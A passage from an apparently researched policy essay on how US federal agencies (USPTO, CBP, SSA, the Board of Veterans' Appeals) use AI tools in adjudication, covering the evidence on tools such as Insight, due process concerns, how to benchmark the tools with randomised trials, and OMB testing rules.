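Compulsory use also makes it harder to find out whether the tool helps. Hanlon gives no figures on how often the tool finds prior art that examiners would otherwise have missed. Measuring this would require examiners to process a random set of applications without the tool, and the memo makes no exception for that. Examiners can still run other searches, and need to, because Similarity Search covers only patent documents, not scientific papers. But an examiner who is short of time may be tempted to stop at the tool's list.

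Applicants can also get an AI search, through a pilot that began in October 2025. Before examination starts, the USPTO sends them a search string and up to ten documents ranked by relevance (Borella, 2026). Applicants don't have to respond, but they can amend, delay or abandon their application. According to Foley & Lardner, the USPTO trained the models on patent texts, classifications, citations and people's ratings of how similar documents are, and left out the names of applicants, inventors and owners to avoid bias. Citations have a similar weakness to the SEC's enforcement data, because they leave out relevant documents that everyone missed.

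The pilot has attracted little interest. Some patent attorneys told S&P Global (2025) that they feared a loss of transparency. The USPTO planned to accept at least 1,600 applications by April 2026 but had received only 169 petitions by 16 April, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026). That day, the agency extended the pilot to 1 June, with a target of at least 3,200 applications, to gather more information on how well it works (USPTO, 2026). It also waived the fee.

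### Contractors

CBP and its suppliers keep the details of the face-matching software secret. When commenters on the proposed rule asked about the training data and models, CBP replied that this information was proprietary. Outsiders can read NIST's results for the supplier's products, but they can't examine the system CBP runs.

As the iris test showed, the agency may not know much more. An agency that can't find the cause of a failure will struggle to fix it, or to notice when someone is trying to fool the system. CBP could reduce this problem without publishing anything by buying only from companies that agree to give its engineers the information they need to investigate errors.

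At the USPTO, Engstrom and colleagues are more concerned about conflicts of interest. A company that classified applications for the agency and also sold services to applicants would have a reason to favour its clients. The classification codes matter to applicants because they affect which group of examiners reviews an application, and some groups grant patents more readily than others. This also gives applicants a reason to game the classifier through their choice of words. Under federal purchasing rules, officials are to identify conflicts of interest before awarding a contract and avoid or reduce the serious ones. The USPTO treats these rules as guidance, to follow "whenever it is appropriate to do so", and Engstrom and colleagues could not tell how well it manages conflicts in practice.

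## Deciding disability claims: the Social Security Administration

Unlike CBP, the SSA built its main tools itself. It struggled with the number of cases. In 2016 it received more than 2.5 million disability claims, and claimants appealed almost 700,000 to a hearing. The average hearing case took 543 days by the end of that fiscal year, up from 426 in 2010, according to *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* that nearly 110,000 people died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on their appeals.

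The result also depended heavily on who heard the case. Some of the SSA's roughly 1,500 administrative law judges granted over 90% of claims, while others granted under 10%. GAO found in *Social Security Disability* that differences remained after it accounted for characteristics of the claimants, judges and hearing offices. But grant rates can't show which judges are wrong. The SSA had tried to narrow the gap through internal oversight, but faced rulings that this violated the independence the APA gives judges.

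A claim starts at a state office, where an examiner works with a medical or psychological consultant. If the office denies the claim, the claimant can ask a different examiner to reconsider it, and then ask for a hearing before a judge. The judge looks at the whole claim afresh and accepts new evidence. The Appeals Council is the last stage inside the agency, and after that the claimant can sue in federal court.

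Adjudicators ask up to five questions in order. They first ask whether the person is doing substantial paid work, then whether the impairment is severe and long-lasting, and then whether it is as serious as one of about 200 listed conditions. If it is not, they ask whether the person can still do their old job and, if not, any other job.

### Changing the order of cases

The Appeals Council assigned cases at random, so an adjudicator might read a claim about a back injury, then one about depression, then another about a back injury. The SSA tried clustering software that grouped similar cases by the claimant's age, impairments, home state and other recorded facts. Each adjudicator kept the same random set of cases but received a suggested order for working through them, so they could research a policy once and apply it to several cases. The agency did not create specialist units instead because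 it read the Administrative Procedure Act as forbidding them.

The SSA reported that clustering cut processing time by 12% and the number of cases that appeals judges sent back to staff attorneys by 7.5%. Engstrom and colleagues could not find out how the agency calculated these figures. Adjudicators chose whether to follow the suggested order, and those who did may already have been faster or more careful. The office was also becoming more productive for other reasons, having set new performance targets and shortened training. Cases closed per employee rose from 94 in 2009 to 161 in 2017, and a before-and-after comparison would credit the software with some of that improvement. The SSA could have avoided both problems by giving the suggested order to a random half of its adjudicators.

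Two other tools predict which claims will succeed and move those claims forward. Quick Disability Determinations, used at the first stage, has a model that scores new applications on factors such as medical history and treatment. It picks out those where a grant is likely and the evidence is easy to obtain, and special units in the state offices decide them. In 2010 the SSA allowed examiners in these units to grant a claim without consulting a medical expert, but they still had to consult one before denying it.

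At the hearing stage, the SSA used a naïve Bayes model, a simple form of supervised learning. The model measures how common each feature, such as an age group or an impairment, was among past grants and denials, then combines the features as if they were unrelated. Features are often related (arthritis is more common in older people, for example), so the model can count the same evidence twice and make overconfident predictions.

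This model predicted too many grants. It rated 10% of cases as likely to win in full, while officials put the average at 2.5–3%. That average is hard to reconcile with the grant rates of individual judges and may cover only some kinds of decision. Overestimates matter less when the agency uses a model only to order a queue, because the ranking can be right even if every probability is too high. The SSA also hid the predictions from adjudicators so that they would not prejudge the cases. Still, each claim that moves forward pushes others back, and a deserving claimant with an unusual condition may wait longer.

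### How Insight checks a draft

Insight, the SSA's most ambitious tool, checks the text of a decision for more than 30 possible problems, which the agency calls quality flags. Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney who had taught himself enough programming to build it, proposed it in 2015. Decision writers use Insight on drafts before a judge issues them, and Appeals Council staff use it to review issued decisions. Some flags are simple, such as one for citing a regulation that doesn't exist.

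The software depends on earlier work to standardise decisions. Appeals Council members had mapped about 2,000 types of decision that the five questions can lead to, and writers used templates that put each finding in a predictable place.

In an invented example, a warehouse worker with a back injury has had her hearing, and a writer drafts a denial stating that she can lift no more than 20 pounds but can return to her old job. Insight takes her date of birth and other details from the SSA's case system, then searches the draft for standard phrases describing what she can do. If the writer used unusual wording, a model trained on labelled decisions may still recognise it. Insight then compares her capacity with the job's entry in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalogue of jobs and their demands. According to the entry, the job requires lifting 50 pounds, so Insight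 flags a conflict and links to the relevant policy.

Insight doesn't recommend an answer, so the writer has to find the cause of the flag. The draft may misstate how much the claimant can lift, or she may be unable to do the job, in which case the judge has to consider whether she could do any other work. The flag could also be wrong, because the job may have changed since the government last updated the dictionary in the late 1990s.

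A more basic limitation is that Insight checks the decision but not the medical evidence behind it. If the draft wrongly stated that the claimant could lift 50 pounds, it would match the dictionary and Insight would not raise this flag.

### The evidence on Insight

The SSA included a flag only if it was more than 80% accurate. The value of this threshold depends on how the agency measured accuracy. If one draft in 20 contains a certain error, a flag that never appears is correct for 95% of drafts but catches no errors. An internal study of two flags found that more than 86% of their warnings were correct. This figure is more useful, but it does not measure how many errors the flags missed.

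The Inspector General surveyed 633 employees with access to Insight, and 302 replied. Of the 274 who had used it, 80% found the flags accurate. Only 30% said it sped up their work, and 11% said it slowed them down. One user said most of Insight's feedback came after the writer had finished the draft, so making corrections took extra time. About 35% said there was no way to submit feedback on the software, apparently unaware that Insight had an option for this.

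A survey like this can't show whether decisions improved. Users can judge the warnings they see but may not notice errors the software missed. Fewer than half of the employees replied, and those who did may have had stronger opinions than the rest. The SSA office responsible for disability policy had not reviewed the flags, so a flag could be consistent and popular and still misapply the policy.

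The best evidence on Insight comes from an SSA study of about 50,000 cases at the Appeals Council. Appeals judges and officers returned 12.6% of the cases that analysts had reviewed with Insight, compared with 21.5% of the others. Analysts who used it also recorded more errors per case (0.9 against 0.7) and finished 4.7 days sooner. However, using Insight was voluntary there, so better analysts may have been more likely to use it.

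At the hearing stage, the SSA did not track whether Insight reduced the number of decisions the Appeals Council sent back, even though this was a stated aim. In 2019 the agency told the Inspector General that Insight could not guarantee a reduction, because many other factors affect that number.

The SSA required writers to use Insight for decisions fully in the claimant's favour but left it optional for denials, even though denials can wrongly deprive someone of benefits. The difference can be defended, because a claimant who wins has no reason to appeal and a mistaken grant may go unnoticed. The SSA planned to extend the requirement to denials.

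Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy have been "limited". Yet they conclude that its release has "proven" that people working with AI can perform significantly better than people alone. The published evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. Two of the four authors, Glaze and Gerald Ray, had helped create the SSA's tools.

A task force of the National Academy of Social Insurance (2025) warned of bias and a lack of transparency in SSA's use of AI for disability decisions, and recommended that people continue to make those decisions.

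### What due process requires

Courts usually use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case, to decide how much process the Constitution requires. They weigh the claimant's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The test favors tools that reduce errors at little cost, and Glaze and colleagues suggest that it may even oblige agencies to adopt them.

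Danielle Citron objects that this balancing looks at one case at a time, whereas software can repeat the same error in thousands of cases. An expensive investigation may not be worthwhile for one claimant, but it could be if it exposed a fault that affected everyone. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud accused nearly 40,000 people, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. Once somebody finds a software error, however, the agency can correct it everywhere at once, which is easier than changing the habits of 1,500 judges.

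Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, therefore argue that due process requires agencies to evaluate their tools, and that adopting AI without evaluating it is probably unconstitutional. They describe a model that Wisconsin used to clear a backlog of unemployment claims. The head of the state's unemployment division said it had made "no mistakes", but state auditors projected weekly error rates of between 5.5% and 26.8%. The model could only clear claims for payment and left the others to staff, so its errors would mostly have favoured claimants. Nobody could say whether it was better or worse than the staff, because there was no comparable figure for human decisions.

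Automation bias could weaken the human check on the SSA's tools, because writers who rely on Insight may stop looking for errors it doesn't flag. The SSA reminds users on the screen that a flag is only a starting point for their own analysis. This may help with false flags, but it does little about errors that Insight misses. The agency could measure the problem by putting known errors into test drafts and checking whether writers who use Insight miss more of the unflagged ones than writers who don't.

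Judges also have a duty to develop the evidence fully and consider the claimant's interests. Engstrom and colleagues worry that clustering could lead an adjudicator to focus on the impairment a group of cases shares and overlook a claimant's other conditions. Keeping the tools voluntary protects judges' independence, but judges with heavy caseloads may come to depend on them anyway. Making the tools compulsory would make decisions more consistent, but it would also repeat the same errors across cases if the flags are wrong.

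Quick Disability Determinations, the fast track for new claims, apparently excluded people whose disability began before a certain time, a criterion that neither the statute nor the regulations explicitly mentioned. This raises the question of whether the criterion required notice and comment. The SSA could defend it as internal management, which is exempt, because it affects only how soon a claim gets attention. But delay has serious consequences for people who can't work, and fast-track examiners could also skip the medical consultation, so the criterion looks less like internal management than it first appears.

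Hearings also have value apart from accuracy. They let an official explain the law and claimants tell their own story, and Engstrom and colleagues warn that pressure for speed could leave too little time for this. The concern seems weaker when a tool leads to a quick grant, since most claimants would presumably rather have the money than a hearing. It is much stronger for denials, because a person who loses without being heard may have no reason to believe that anyone considered their circumstances, even if the decision was correct.

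### When human review fails

Many of these arguments depend on a human reviewer catching the software's mistakes. An experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, gives reason to doubt that this will happen. For nearly 15 years, the Board sent a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions to a team of full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

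*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, compared drafts that went through this review with drafts that did not, using data on nearly 600,000 cases. One co-author, David Ames, had run the Board's quality review office. Because the Board chose the drafts at random, the two groups should have been alike apart from the review. The study found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court overturned the Board's decisions. The review may still have helped in individual cases, since it led to corrections in only some of the drafts.

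The researchers blamed how the Board measured its performance. The same program was supposed to correct errors and produce an accuracy score, so the Board looked better if its reviewers found fewer errors. Ho and Marcus, in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, wrote that this arrangement gave the Board "no incentive to improve". The Board still checks a random sample of drafts, but GAO later found that the Board had not fully assessed what caused the most common errors.

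Adding a person to check an AI tool may therefore achieve little if that person applies a lenient standard or has no reason to find mistakes. An agency has to test both the human review and the software. The Board's program also shows that an agency can randomly assign cases to different procedures for years while continuing its work.

### A worked example of benchmarking

Benchmarking would apply the same method to a tool such as Insight. In an invented example, judges and writers make a material error in 10% of decisions, and the SSA wants to know whether Insight reduces this to 8%. The agency randomly assigns some cases to staff who use Insight and others to staff who don't. Experienced reviewers then read each file and decision without knowing whether the staff used Insight.

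The SSA needs enough cases to tell a real improvement from chance. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The number of cases needed in each group is then approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

The first two numbers correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The middle part measures how much error rates vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the improvement the SSA hopes to detect. Smaller improvements therefore need much larger samples. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 9% would take about 13,500 cases in each group.

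The two groups of 3,200 would together make up less than 1% of the cases that claimants appealed to a hearing in 2016. The SSA could easily find that many cases, but it would be harder to establish which decisions were correct. If reviewers wrongly classified 10% of correct decisions and 10% of incorrect ones, the measured error rates would be 18% and 16.4%, a smaller difference than the real one. The SSA would then need about 8,700 cases in each group. Because judges disagree so much, it would probably have to use several reviewers for difficult cases.

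The agency would also have to decide whether to randomise cases or writers. If it randomised cases, a writer who used Insight on some may learn from its flags and make fewer errors on the others, which would hide part of the benefit. Assigning whole offices avoids this but requires more cases, because decisions from the same office tend to be similar. Some claimants would go without the tool during the test, but that is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the tool helps.

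### What federal policy requires

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set testing requirements in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). This memo replaced the Biden administration's 2024 guidance, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that it kept much of the earlier approach, including testing before use and continued monitoring.

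The requirements cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. A tool can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. The SSA could argue that Insight does not qualify, because it comments on a draft and the judge decides the claim. The agency might find it harder to exclude a model that determines who gets a faster decision.

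Agencies must test high-impact AI tools before deployment, assess their likely effects, monitor them and train the people who use them. Where appropriate, they must also offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. The assessment has to compare the tool's expected benefits with the agency's existing process, which makes it close to benchmarking. But agencies can support this comparison with either "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", and the memo does not require them to assign cases at random.

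OMB gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to document that they followed these practices. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. An agency could include a randomised comparison in its assessment, but a staff survey might also meet the memo's requirements.
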